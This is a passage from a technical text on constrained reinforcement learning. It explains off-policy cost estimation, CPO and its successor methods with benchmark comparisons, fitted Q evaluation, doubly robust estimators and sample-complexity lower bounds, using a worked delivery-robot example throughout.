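If π never drives fast, no amount of data is enough. The ratio for driving fast would have a zero denominator, and the estimator converges to zero cost. One warning sign is that the weights don't average 1. With p = 0.1 and q = 0 in the log, they average 0.75, because a quarter of the new policy's trajectories cannot occur in the data. Since no episode costs more than 1, the engineers can conclude that the new policy's cost return is at most 0.25. This check is unreliable on long routes, because the average weight has very high variance.

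Learning can also reduce coverage. Kakade and Langford give a two-state example in which ordinary gradient training makes the agent more likely to stay in one state. The share of time it spends in the other state drops from 20% to as little as one ten-millionth, leaving almost no data with which to improve its behaviour there. A Lagrange multiplier can have a similar effect on costly states. When the multiplier is large, the agent avoids them, and its recent data then give little indication of what would happen if it returned.

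Kakade and Langford's remedy is to let the agent start some episodes in states it would seldom reach by itself. Their guarantee for the final policy depends on the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy visits a state and how often that state appears in the data. Choosing starting states more evenly keeps this ratio down.

The robot's engineers could place it directly on the shortcut and let it choose its speed with q = 0.1. A fast run then has a weight of 5 instead of 25. If they know that the robot reaches the shortcut whenever it turns in, they can multiply the estimated cost on the shortcut by 0.5 to get the new policy's cost return. They then need about 900 episodes instead of 9,900 for the same accuracy. About 90 of the 900 are fast runs, nearly as many as the 99 in the longer log.

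## Approximating the constraint near the current policy

A learning agent has to evaluate a new policy at every update, and it can't collect thousands of episodes each time. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, considers only policies close to the current one and assumes that they lead the agent to the same states.

### Borrowing the old policy's states

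The exact difference between two cost returns averages the old policy's cost advantages over the states that the new policy visits. CPO replaces the unknown distribution d^π′ with d^π:

L_C(π′) = J_C(π) + (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a π′(a | s) A_C^π(s, a)

L_C is called a surrogate for the cost return, and the return has a surrogate of the same form. The agent can estimate every term from its latest trajectories.

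For the robot's cautious log (p = q = 0.1) and the bolder policy (p = q = 0.5), the surrogate is the misleading estimate of 0.09 from before, against a true cost return of 0.25. To see what is missing, write Δp and Δq for the changes in the two probabilities. The true cost return of the new policy is

(p + Δp)(q + Δq) = pq + qΔp + pΔq + ΔpΔq

and the surrogate contains only the first three terms. It counts the extra trips through the shortcut at the old rate of speeding, and the extra speeding on the old number of trips. It leaves out the extra speeding on the extra trips, which is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

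| p and q under the new policy | Surrogate | True cost return | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.012 | 0.0121 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

When both changes are ten times smaller, the missing term is a hundred times smaller. The same holds for any MDP. The old policy's advantages average to zero under its own actions, so their average under slightly different actions is small, and so is the change in state frequencies. The surrogate's error is the product of these two small quantities, so the surrogate and the true cost return have the same value and the same slope at π.

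The error can have either sign. If p rises while q falls, the product ΔpΔq is negative and the surrogate overestimates the cost. If only one of the two probabilities changes, the surrogate is exact.

### How large the error can be

To bound the error, write Ā(s) for the old policy's cost advantage in state s, averaged over the new policy's actions. The surrogate's error is

(1/(1 − γ)) Σ_s (d^π′(s) − d^π(s)) Ā(s)

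Let ε be the largest value of |Ā(s)| over all states. The error is then at most ε/(1 − γ) times the total change in state frequencies, Σ_s |d^π′(s) − d^π(s)|.

Subtracting the two policies' flow equations bounds this total change. In vector form,

d^π′ − d^π = γP_π′(d^π′ − d^π) + γ(P_π′ − P_π)d^π

The last term is the weight that the new policy diverts from the old policy's path in one step. Its size depends on the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities,

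D_TV(s) = ½ Σ_a |π′(a | s) − π(a | s)|

which is the share of probability that moves from some actions to others. In total, the diverted weight is at most 2γ times the average of D_TV over d^π. The first term on the right carries earlier diversions forward, shrunk by γ at each step, so the sum over all steps is at most 1/(1 − γ) times as large. Putting the pieces together gives the bound of Achiam and colleagues:

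J_C(π′) ≤ L_C(π′) + (2γε/(1 − γ)²) · E_{s∼d^π}[D_TV(s)]

Earlier bounds used the largest D_TV across all states. The average is easier to work with because the agent can estimate it from its own data.

Trust-region methods usually measure the distance between policies with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead:

D_KL(s) = Σ_a π′(a | s) log(π′(a | s)/π(a | s))

By Pinsker's inequality, D_TV is at most √(D_KL/2), and the same relation holds for the averages over states. CPO requires the surrogate cost to be at most b and the average KL divergence to be at most δ. Every such update therefore satisfies

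J_C(π′) ≤ b + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)²

For the robot, the jump from 0.1 to 0.5 has a KL divergence of 0.51 in each state, about fifty times a typical δ of 0.01. A limit of 0.01 would let p and q rise together only to about 0.145, where the surrogate predicts a cost of 0.019 and the true cost is 0.021.

### What the guarantee is worth

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound allows the cost return to exceed the limit by about 1,400. If each step costs between 0 and 1, no policy's discounted cost can be more than 100, so the bound is correct but rules out no policy. The same is true with the settings of CPO's own experiments, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, where the allowed excess is about 5,600 and the largest possible discounted cost is 200.

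A smaller ε would reduce the permitted excess, which at γ = 0.99 falls below 100 once ε is under about 0.07. But ε is a maximum over all states, including those the agent has never visited, so we can't confirm from the data that it is small. Smaller steps would also reduce the excess, but keeping it below 1 with ε = 1 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, two million times smaller than the value in the experiments.

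Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that adds the worst-case error to the surrogate cost. If the starting policy is feasible and the estimates are exact, this update keeps every policy feasible and never lowers the return. They then replace it with the trust region because, when γ is near 1, the penalty on policy change is so large that the steps would be too small to be practical.

The average KL divergence can also stay small when the policy changes a lot in rare states. If the robot reaches the shortcut in 10% of deliveries, a limit of 0.01 on the average over its decisions lets q rise from 0.1 to about 0.27 in one update, provided p stays the same. If it reaches the shortcut in only 1% of deliveries, q can rise to about 0.69. The log contains few fast runs in either case, so the agent's estimate of their cost is poor where the policy may change most.

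The guarantee still shows that the violation shrinks to zero as the steps get smaller. It also applies afresh at each update, when the agent measures J_C again with new trajectories, so the permitted excesses don't add up over training. But it assumes exact advantages and cost returns. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) extends CPO's bounds and acknowledges that these bounds leave out estimation errors and loosen as the discount factor approaches 1.

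### One update, step by step

A neural network policy has thousands of parameters, and solving the surrogate problem exactly would be too expensive. CPO therefore simplifies it near the current parameters. Let x be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of the surrogate return, a the gradient of the surrogate cost, and c = J_C(π) − b the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit. The average KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at x = 0, so its first non-zero term is quadratic, with a matrix H known as the Fisher information matrix. The simplified problem is

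maximise gᵀx subject to c + aᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

This problem is convex, and its dual has one multiplier for each cost limit and one for the trust region. With a single cost limit, the solution is

x = (1/η) H⁻¹(g − λa)

where λ is the price of cost and η is the multiplier for the trust region. If both constraints bind,

λ = (gᵀH⁻¹a + ηc)/(aᵀH⁻¹a)

CPO calculates λ from scratch at every update, so λ cannot lag behind the policy as it does in the usual multiplier update. Inverting H is impractical for a large network, so CPO approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹a with the conjugate gradient method.

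Suppose the robot treats p and q as its parameters and starts at p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, where its cost equals the limit of 0.1. With δ = 0.01, the multiplier is λ ≈ 2.9. The update moves the robot to p ≈ 0.246 and q ≈ 0.385, which raises its return from 0.40 to 0.44. The surrogate predicts that the cost stays at 0.1, but the true cost falls to 0.095. Driving fast less often lowers the cost, which lets the robot take the shortcut more often without exceeding the limit.

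Sometimes no policy in the trust region satisfies the linearised limit. This happens when c is positive and c²/(aᵀH⁻¹a) is greater than 2δ. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step that only reduces cost:

x = −√(2δ/(aᵀH⁻¹a)) H⁻¹a

The robot starts at p = q = 0.5 with a cost of 0.25. One recovery step moves it to p = 0.45 and q = 0.4, which lowers its cost to 0.18 and its return from 1.0 to 0.81. A second recovery step lowers the cost to about 0.12, after which the trust region contains policies that satisfy the linearised limit.

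After either kind of step, a backtracking line search shortens the proposed change until the sampled surrogate cost and KL divergence are within their limits. This corrects errors from the linear and quadratic approximations. The search can't detect the missing ΔpΔq term because it checks the surrogate cost, not the new policy's actual cost.

For this reason Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin, which they call cost shaping. They replace C with a larger cost C⁺ = C + Δ, where Δ is the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps. A small neural network learns this prediction during training. The extra cost also makes costs less sparse, because the agent receives some cost before it reaches an unsafe state.

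### The Circle and Gather experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two kinds of simulated task. In Circle, an agent earns reward for running quickly around a large circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrow central strip. In Gather, it earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

The experiments used three agents: a point mass with two controls, a four-legged "ant" with eight and a simple humanoid with ten. All three attempted Circle, and the first two also attempted Gather. The cost limits were 5 or 10 in Circle and 0.1 or 0.2 in Gather. The point-mass tasks used five random seeds and the others used ten.

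One baseline was trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which takes the same kind of step without a cost limit. It exceeded the limits, so meeting them required the agents to behave differently. The other baseline, primal-dual optimisation (PDO), had the same trust region as CPO but adjusted its multiplier gradually. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training in all five tasks. PDO usually met the limit in the end, but often over- or undercorrected during training. In Ant-Circle, its cost jumped after about 350 iterations, when the ant learned to run and the multiplier was still too low. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the point-mass tasks but could greatly reduce the return.

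Most of these plots show the shaped cost C⁺, which CPO limited. Only the Point-Gather plot shows the original cost C, because that task was too short to need shaping. Since C⁺ is never less than C, a shaped cost at the limit implies an original cost at or below it. But a spike in the shaped cost doesn't necessarily mean that the agent broke the original limit, so the plots don't show exactly how many more violations PDO caused. In a separate comparison that measured the original cost, CPO nearly met the limit without shaping, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining excess.

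Achiam and colleagues also trained agents with TRPO on fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 per unit of shaped cost. In Ant-Circle, the agent trained with a penalty of 1 ran fast but incurred very high costs, while the one trained with a penalty of 5 avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward. A value between 1 and 5 might have worked, but a designer would have had to search for it, whereas CPO sets the penalty automatically during training.

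CPO also needed some tuning for the ant and the humanoid. The method for estimating cost advantages had to give less weight to distant costs, because otherwise CPO overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps.

### Weaker results on other tasks

Two years later, Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested constrained methods on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites these tests as evidence that CPO can exceed its cost limits, and attributes this to inaccurate cost estimates. Simpler Lagrangian methods often earned more reward than CPO. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) reports the same reward advantage on several of its own tasks.

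They name three sources of error in CPO: noise from the sampled trajectories, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method. Their method, FOCOPS, removes the last two. It first finds the best policy for the surrogate problem without requiring that a neural network can represent it:

π*(a | s) = π(a | s) exp((A^π(s, a) − λA_C^π(s, a))/η)/Z(s)

Here Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Actions with a high reward advantage become more likely, and those with a high cost advantage less likely. FOCOPS then trains the network to match π*, using ordinary gradient steps and only the states the old policy visited. It ignores states where the policy has already moved too far, and stops when the average KL divergence exceeds δ.

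In theory, λ and η come from solving a dual problem, as in CPO. This takes too much computation for large problems, so Zhang and colleagues fix η and gradually adjust λ using the old policy's cost. The worst-case bound applies to π* with the exact multipliers, not to the network that the practical method produces. For the robot at p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, suppose λ = 2, the correct multiplier for the whole problem, and η = 1.5, the value that worked best in their experiments. The target π* then has p ≈ 0.33, the same q and a cost of 0.16. Stopping early limits how far the network moves toward this target, but λ = 2 does not by itself keep the robot within its cost limit, as CPO's multiplier of 2.9 does at the same point.

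Zhang and colleagues trained six simulated robots to move under a speed limit of half the speed an unconstrained agent had reached. The table gives average results over ten seeds.

| Robot | Cost limit | CPO reward | CPO cost | FOCOPS reward | FOCOPS cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.1 | 1,406 | 100.3 | 1,830 | 102.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 152.0 | 1,471 | 150.1 | 1,612 | 152.4 |
| Hopper | 82.8 | 1,167 | 80.4 | 1,953 | 81.8 |
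| Humanoid | 20.1 | 3,953 | 15.8 | 4,530 | 18.6 |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
| Walker2d | 81.9 | 1,040 | 78.1 | 2,486 | 81.3 |

FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO on every robot, but CPO met all six cost limits on average and FOCOPS did not. A Lagrangian version of TRPO exceeded four of the limits, by nearly 9% on HalfCheetah. On Ant-Circle with a limit of 50, FOCOPS earned a reward of 966 and CPO earned 391, at almost the same constraint cost.

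### Returning to the limit after a violation

CPO's recovery step ignores reward until the policy is close to the limit again. In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) instead handle reward and cost in separate steps. Their method, PCPO, first takes a TRPO step that ignores the cost. It then projects the result onto the linearised constraint, moving to the closest policy whose surrogate cost is within the limit. This projection always has a solution as long as the cost gradient isn't zero.

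One PCPO update moves the robot's policy from p = q = 0.5 to p ≈ 0.42 and q ≈ 0.28. The predicted cost under the surrogate is 0.1, and the true cost is 0.117. CPO needs two recovery steps to get about as far, and both methods end with a return of about 0.65. PCPO needs only one update because its projection can leave the trust region. Here the new policy's KL divergence from the old one is about 0.04, four times δ. The worst-case bound of Yang and colleagues therefore matches CPO's when the starting policy is feasible, but grows with the size of any existing violation.

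They tested PCPO on Circle, Gather and two traffic tasks, with five runs each. In one traffic task, the agent controlled traffic lights and had to avoid keeping any of them red for too long. Across tasks, PCPO averaged about 3.5 times less constraint violation and 15% more reward than earlier methods. For the same reward, it had 66 times less violation than CPO in Point-Circle and 15 times less in Point-Gather. All methods used δ = 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in CPO's original experiments, so CPO also recovered in much smaller steps than usual. Even with this δ, the worst-case excess at γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 is 140, which is more than the largest possible cost. Zhang and colleagues point out that PCPO doesn't consistently outperform CPO.

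Xuan and colleagues keep a separate recovery step but try to protect the reward. Their method sets a new weight for each sampled action directly, without a multiplier or the matrix H, and then trains the network to match these weights. When the current policy exceeds the cost limit, the method searches for the change that reduces cost most without reducing the surrogate return. If no such change can restore feasibility, it uses the feasible one that reduces the return least. Like CPO, the method reweights the logged actions but not the state frequencies.

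CSPO, from Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, adds a correction to an ordinary Lagrangian method. When the surrogate cost exceeds the limit by an amount v, the price of cost temporarily rises from λ to

λ + αv/(‖a‖² + κ)

where a is again the gradient of the surrogate cost, α is a number between 0 and 1, and κ prevents division by zero. If a small change in the parameters has a large effect on cost, the extra price is low, so the agent doesn't overshoot. If the effect is small, the extra price is high. The correction disappears once the policy is feasible, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal. The method relies on an accurate cost gradient, which Belouadah and colleagues admit may be noisy when costs are sparse.

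They compared twelve methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds for each task. The table shows return and cost near the end of training for three of the tasks. PPO-Lag is a Lagrangian version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits each update by clipping the importance ratios of individual actions.

| Task | PPO-Lag | CPO | FOCOPS | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
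| Humanoid | 6,415 at cost 25.5 | 6,213 at cost 18.3 | 5,296 at cost 26.7 | 6,497 at cost 18.0 |
| CarGoal | 27.7 at cost 26.8 | 26.7 at cost 27.4 | 20.8 at cost 31.0 | 27.1 at cost 24.0 |
| PointGoal | 21.8 at cost 22.0 | 22.6 at cost 26.9 | 15.6 at cost 30.8 | 23.8 at cost 23.7 |

CPO also exceeded the limit on Hopper, with a cost of 28.1, and on CarButton, with 33.3. CSPO met the limit in all nine tasks, and in each of the four navigation tasks it had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. It was not always the best in the locomotion tasks, such as HalfCheetah, where FOCOPS had a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3 and CSPO had a return of 2,008 at a cost of 15.5.

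FOCOPS therefore did very well in its own paper's experiments and poorly on most of these tasks. Part of the reason may be the type of cost. A robot with a limit on total speed incurs some cost at almost every step, which makes its cost return easy to estimate. A robot that must avoid hazards incurs costs less regularly, and every method that relies on the surrogate needs good cost estimates. Differences in tuning could also matter, since each new method's developers chose the settings for the comparison.

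### Surrogates for rare or future violations

The same approximation works for limits on more than the mean. Tangri and Calliess apply it to the chance constraint P(X > B) ≤ α. Violations are too rare for a reliable direct estimate, so they use Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean m and variance σ² of an episode's cost X. The constraint holds if m ≤ B and

(1/α − 1)σ² ≤ (B − m)²

They compute the variance from the means of X and X². They add the running cost to the state so that X², like X, is a sum of per-step costs. Both means then have surrogates like CPO's. In tests on three benchmarks, only their method reliably met the probability limit in every environment during training.

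Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with this mean and variance, so a constraint based on it can be much stricter than necessary. The robot's cost is either 0 or 1. With B = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the original constraint allows the robot to drive fast in 5% of deliveries, but the Cantelli constraint allows only 1.3%. With B just below 1, the original limit is still 5%, since a fast delivery still exceeds the budget, but the Cantelli limit rises to almost 5%.

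Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, also address the lack of data on rare violations. They replace the cost return with a learned measure of how likely the current policy is to lead to a violation, and how soon. If the updates for reward and safety conflict, their method removes the part of each that works against the other. In theory, a small enough update then improves both, though the proof assumes exact gradients and the basic model assumes deterministic transitions. In an emergency-braking task, the method stayed feasible from every state tested and came within 1.05% of the best possible result on average.

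### When the state is a text

Language-model training often relies on the same approximation. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). Developers typically generate a batch of responses and take several gradient steps on it. After the first step, the samples come from an outdated policy. Generation and training may also run on different software, which can round the same model's probabilities slightly differently.

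PPO-style training multiplies each token's advantage by that token's importance ratio. It leaves out the ratio for the text before the token, so it combines the new policy's actions with the old policy's states, as CPO's surrogate does. Clipping doesn't solve this problem, because it limits each token's ratio separately. A ratio of 1.001 is well within the usual clipping range of about 0.8 to 1.2, but if every token has this ratio, a text of 1,000 tokens is 2.7 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one.

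A version of the earlier bound shows how the error depends on length. Suppose that a response of T tokens has a total cost between 0 and 1, and that at each token the new policy moves at most a share α of the probability to other tokens. The old policy's cost advantages, averaged over the new policy's next token, are then at most α in size, and the probability of the texts reached after t tokens shifts by at most tα in total variation. Adding up the products over all tokens gives a surrogate error of at most about α²T², so doubling the length of the response quadruples the bound. With α = 0.001, the bound is about 0.01 for a response of 100 tokens and about 1, the whole range of the cost, for a response of 1,000 tokens. Both figures are worst cases.

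Unlike the robot's engineers, the developers can calculate the missing ratio exactly. Each token extends the text in only one known way, so the ratio for a text is the product of its tokens' ratios. Multiplying by this product removes the error but brings back the variance of trajectory weights. If the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average squared weight is about 1.5 after 1,000 tokens and 55 after 10,000.

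## Estimating costs with learned value functions

The surrogate in CPO works only for small policy changes, and importance sampling needs very long logs for large ones. A third approach is to learn from the log what each action leads to and use this to calculate the new policy's cost. This can take far less data, but its errors are harder to detect.

### Fitted Q evaluation

The expected cost of an action is the cost of the current step plus the discounted expected cost of everything after it:

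Q_C^π′(s, a) = E[ C(s, a, s′) + γ Σ_{a′} π′(a′ | s′) Q_C^π′(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for costs. The expectation is over the next state s′, which depends only on the environment, so a logged step is a valid sample whichever policy produced it. The new policy enters only through its own action probabilities at s′. Fitted Q evaluation solves the equation by repeated regression:

1. Set Q_0(s, a) = 0 for every state and action.
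2. For every logged step (s, a, c, s′), compute the target y = c + γ Σ_{a′} π′(a′ | s′) Q_{k−1}(s′, a′). If the episode ended there, y is just c.
3. Find the function Q_k that predicts y from (s, a) with the smallest squared error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until Q_k stops changing.
5. Average Σ_a π′(a | s_0) Q_k(s_0, a) over the starting states. This is the estimate of J_C(π′).

After k rounds, Q_k estimates the cost of the next k steps, so an episode of H steps needs H rounds. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) describes the version with linear regression. This version starts at the last step of the episode and works backwards, with a separate regression for each step.

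The robot's engineers still have the cautious log (p = q = 0.1) and want to estimate the cost of the bolder policy (p = q = 0.5). With so few states, the regression is a table of averages. Suppose the log contains a single fast run. Round one then assigns a cost of 1 to driving fast and 0 to everything else. Round two assigns turning into the shortcut a cost of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The estimated cost return is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which equals the true value.

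Importance sampling needed about 9,900 episodes for a standard error of 0.025. With a learned value function, one fast run is enough, and a log of 460 episodes has a 99% chance of containing one. The engineers can reuse the same observation for any other policy. For new probabilities p′ and q′, the calculation gives p′q′. They also don't need to know the old policy's probabilities, which helps if a human driver produced the log.

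The saving is larger on the route with ten choices. Suppose every risky choice costs 1 and the state is the robot's position on the route. The table has 20 cells, two for each position, and in 100 episodes each risky action occurs about ten times. The chance that at least one cell is empty is about 0.03%, and a full table gives the new policy's exact cost of 5. The calculation combines steps from different episodes, so no single episode has to resemble what the new policy would do from start to finish. This works only if the position is enough to predict what comes next.

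These answers are exact because the robot's environment has no randomness. If driving fast costs 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, the engineers have to average over several fast runs. The standard error with k fast runs is 0.25/√k. For a standard error of 0.025, they need 100 fast runs, or about 10,000 episodes, as many as the tree-MDP bound requires.

### Bias from the wrong function class

If the log has no fast run, the table has an empty cell, which the engineers can see and fill with the highest possible cost, 1, to be safe. Most real problems have too many states for a table, so engineers use a linear function or a neural network instead. Either one returns a number for every state and action, whether or not the log contains anything similar.

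Suppose the engineers' function doesn't use the robot's speed and has one value w for everything that happens on the shortcut. Regression sets w to the average cost logged there, which is 0.1 because the old policy drove fast one time in ten. The estimated cost return is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is half the limit and a fifth of the true value. A longer log doesn't correct the error, because the estimate converges to 0.05.

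This error is a bias, and the engineers cannot detect it from the estimate alone. Jiang and Li point out that the bias of a regression estimate is generally hard to measure from data, and they regard this as the main weakness of the approach. The engineers could choose a more flexible function, but it would need more data, and they would still not know whether it was flexible enough.

### The doubly robust estimator

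Jiang and Li use importance sampling to correct the learned values. For a single decision, let Q̂ be any estimate of the action costs, let V̂(s) = Σ_a π′(a | s) Q̂(s, a), and let ρ be the importance ratio of the logged action. The estimate is

V̂(s) + ρ(c − Q̂(s, a))

The average of ρQ̂(s, a) over the old policy's actions is V̂(s), so the two learned terms cancel on average and leave ρc, the importance-sampling estimate, which is unbiased. If Q̂ is close to the observed costs, the difference in the bracket is small, so a large ratio ρ multiplies only a small number.

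To extend this to whole episodes, Jiang and Li write per-decision importance sampling backwards. Let G_t be the estimated cost from step t onwards, with G = 0 after the last step:

G_t = ρ_t(c_t + γG_{t+1})

Each step now looks like a single decision with the outcome c_t + γG_{t+1}, and the same correction applies:

D_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t(c_t + γD_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t))

D_0 is the doubly robust estimate from one episode. With Q̂ = 0, it reduces to per-decision importance sampling. Statisticians chose the name for problems in which the ratios are also unknown. In those problems, the estimate converges to the truth if either the ratios or the values are right. The robot's engineers already know the ratios, so they benefit from the estimate's lower variance.

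Suppose the engineers used an older data set and estimated the cost of a fast run at 0.8 instead of 1. Then V̂ is 0.4 on the shortcut and 0.2 at the junction. Every episode without a fast run gives D_0 = 0.2. A fast run gives 0.4 + 5 × (1 − 0.8) = 1.4 at the shortcut, and 0.2 + 5 × (1.4 − 0.4) = 5.2 at the junction. Fast runs make up 1% of episodes, so the average of D_0 is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 5.2 = 0.25.

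| Learned cost on the shortcut | Estimate from learned values alone | Doubly robust average | Variance per episode | Episodes for a standard error of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both speeds | 0 | 0.25 | 6.19 | 9,900 |
| 0.1 for both speeds | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5.03 | 8,000 |
| 0.8 fast, 0 slow | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 fast, 0 slow | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The correction removes the bias in every row, but only good learned values reduce the variance by much. Rare events also remain a problem. In the third row, any log without fast runs gives an estimate of 0.2 with a computed standard error of zero. This estimate is still much closer to the truth than the estimate of zero from importance sampling.

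### Which variance is left

Jiang and Li split the variance of D_t by its sources. With Δ = Q̂ − Q_C^π′ for the error in the learned values, and the subscript t for "given everything before step t",

Var_t(D_t) = Var_t(V(s_t)) + E_t[Var(ρ_tΔ(s_t, a_t) | s_t)] + E_t[ρ_t² Var(c_t)] + γ² E_t[ρ_t² Var_{t+1}(D_{t+1})]

The four terms come from the random state, the random action, the random cost and all later steps. Q̂ appears only in the action term and in the same term for later steps. If the learned values are perfect, they therefore remove the noise from the old policy's choices but none of the noise from the environment. In a tree MDP, the remaining noise equals the lower bound given earlier.

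Jiang and Li also give a variant that removes noise from state transitions by comparing each outcome with a prediction for the next state that the robot actually reached. The engineers need a good model of the transitions to use it, and errors in the model bring back some bias. The bias is at most εV_max(γ + γ² + … + γ^H), where ε is the largest total error in the next-state probabilities for any state and action, and V_max is the largest learned value. The variant suits problems with well-understood dynamics and uncertain rewards. In constrained problems the opposite is common, because the designer wrote the cost function but doesn't know how the environment will respond.

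The estimator is unbiased only if Q̂ is fitted to different episodes from the ones it corrects. Jiang and Li therefore split the log in two, fit Q̂ on one half and compute the estimate on the other. They then swap the halves, repeat the calculation and average the two results, so that every episode contributes to the estimate.

### Jiang and Li's experiments

In Mountain Car, the behaviour policy chose among three actions at random for 100 steps. Jiang and Li trained a policy on 2,000 episodes, then mixed it with 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the random policy to get four target policies. They had 5,000 further episodes for evaluation and repeated the experiment more than 4,000 times. With a suitable split of the data, the doubly robust estimator had a smaller error than ordinary or self-normalised importance sampling on all four targets, although those two methods used every episode. Even with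 a constant guess for Q̂, the doubly robust estimator was usually better than importance sampling.

The results were less clear on a sailing task with random winds. Self-normalised importance sampling was as good as the doubly robust estimator on two of the four targets. On another, the doubly robust estimator was clearly better than all the others, including the regression estimate.

The last test used records of emails to potential donors from a 1998 data-mining competition. Nobody knows how a different email policy would have done, so Jiang and Li fitted a simulator to the records and treated its results as the truth. They gave the estimators an almost perfect transition model but a poor reward model, as their variant assumes. The variant was the best estimator for every target policy. Regression came second when the policies were very different, and importance sampling came second when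 they were similar.

They also used the estimator in the cautious rule for adopting new policies. The agent could then accept policies very different from its own, and it earned much more reward than with importance sampling. When the candidate policies were deliberately bad and the log had 5,000 episodes, the rule was at least as safe with this estimator as with importance sampling and the same margin. All of these tests concerned rewards, and none had a rare cost like the robot's.

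### Errors that grow at every step

The biased estimates so far came from functions that could not represent the true costs, but fitted Q evaluation may fail even with functions that can. Suppose state A leads to state B, B leads back to itself, and every step costs zero on average. A single feature with weight w, equal to 1 in A and 2 in B, gives estimates of w and 2w, which are correct when w = 0.

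If the log contains A and B equally often, each round of regression multiplies w by 1.2γ. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 1.19, and an error of 0.01 grows to about 300,000 after 100 rounds. If the data came from running the process from A, B would make up 99% of the discounted visits, the factor would be about 0.992, and the error would shrink. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy studied similar examples in the 1990s.

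A different algorithm can solve this small example, but Wang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid the problem in general. They assume that every policy's value function is exactly linear in d features, and that the log covers all directions of the feature space as evenly as possible. Even under these generous assumptions, any algorithm may need on the order of (d/2)^H samples, where H is the number of steps in an episode, to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9.

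The example has two actions, and each step has d/2 ordinary states plus one special state. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features divided by √(d/2), so its value is √(d/2) times the value of each ordinary state. One action always leads to the next step's special state, so a small value at the last step grows by a factor of √(d/2) at every earlier step. The log contains every ordinary state but no special states.

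The only uncertainty is about the outcome at the last step, which is +1 or −1. Every policy that begins in the special state has value 0 if the two outcomes are equally likely, and value 1 if their average is (d/2)^(−H/2). With d = 8 features and H = 20 steps, this average is about one in a million, and distinguishing it from zero takes on the order of 10¹² samples.

Wang and colleagues show two ways to avoid this problem. The first is to use a log whose states resemble those the new policy would visit. Their bound on the squared error of the linear method includes a product C_1C_2…C_H, where C_h measures how poorly the data at step h cover the features the policy reaches there. If each factor is 1.1, the product over 100 steps is about 14,000, so the mismatch has to be very small when episodes are long. The second is to assume a stronger condition on the function class, called completeness.

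### States that the policy can never reach

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, shows that the difficulty in Wang and colleagues' example does not come only from the log omitting the special states. The paper assumes concentrability, which means that no policy can reach any state-action pair at any step with a probability more than C times its share of the data. In the paper's example, C is 16 and the engineers know that the true value function is one of two candidates. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as S^(1/3), where S is the number of states.

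In this example, one action leads to a large group of states, only some of which are reachable. Reachable states lead to a reward of 1 per step with probability α and to no reward otherwise. The log contains every state in the group equally often and does not record which are reachable.

| Share of the group that is reachable | α | Share of logged steps that lead to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
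| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

The policy earns twice as much in the second case, but the total counts in the two logs look alike. The unreachable states lead to a different outcome, whose total share is also the same in both logs. To tell the cases apart, an algorithm needs a log in which the same states appear several times, and when there are many states, that log must be long. Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage, because the extra data that cause the harm come from states the policy never visits. Anyone who could run the policy would find its value quickly.

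For a billion states, the constants in their proof give a minimum of only about 50 samples. The bound matters when the state is something like a camera image, because the number of possible images is enormous. Foster and colleagues extend the result to policy evaluation and to logs produced by real policies. For these logs, the number of samples must grow either with the number of states or exponentially with C or the horizon 1/(1 − γ).

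### What completeness adds

A function class is Bellman-complete for π′ if using any function in the class to compute the expected targets of fitted Q evaluation, for every state and action, gives a function that is also in the class. Each regression then has a correct answer within the class, and approximation errors do not build up from round to round. Chen and Jiang showed in 2019 that completeness and good coverage together are enough for fitted Q evaluation to succeed with a moderate number of samples.

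A table is always complete. The single feature in the example with A and B doesn't give a complete class, because both states lead to B and so get the same target, 2γw, while every function in the class makes B's value twice A's. The class in Foster and colleagues' example isn't complete either, and completing it would require adding exponentially many functions.

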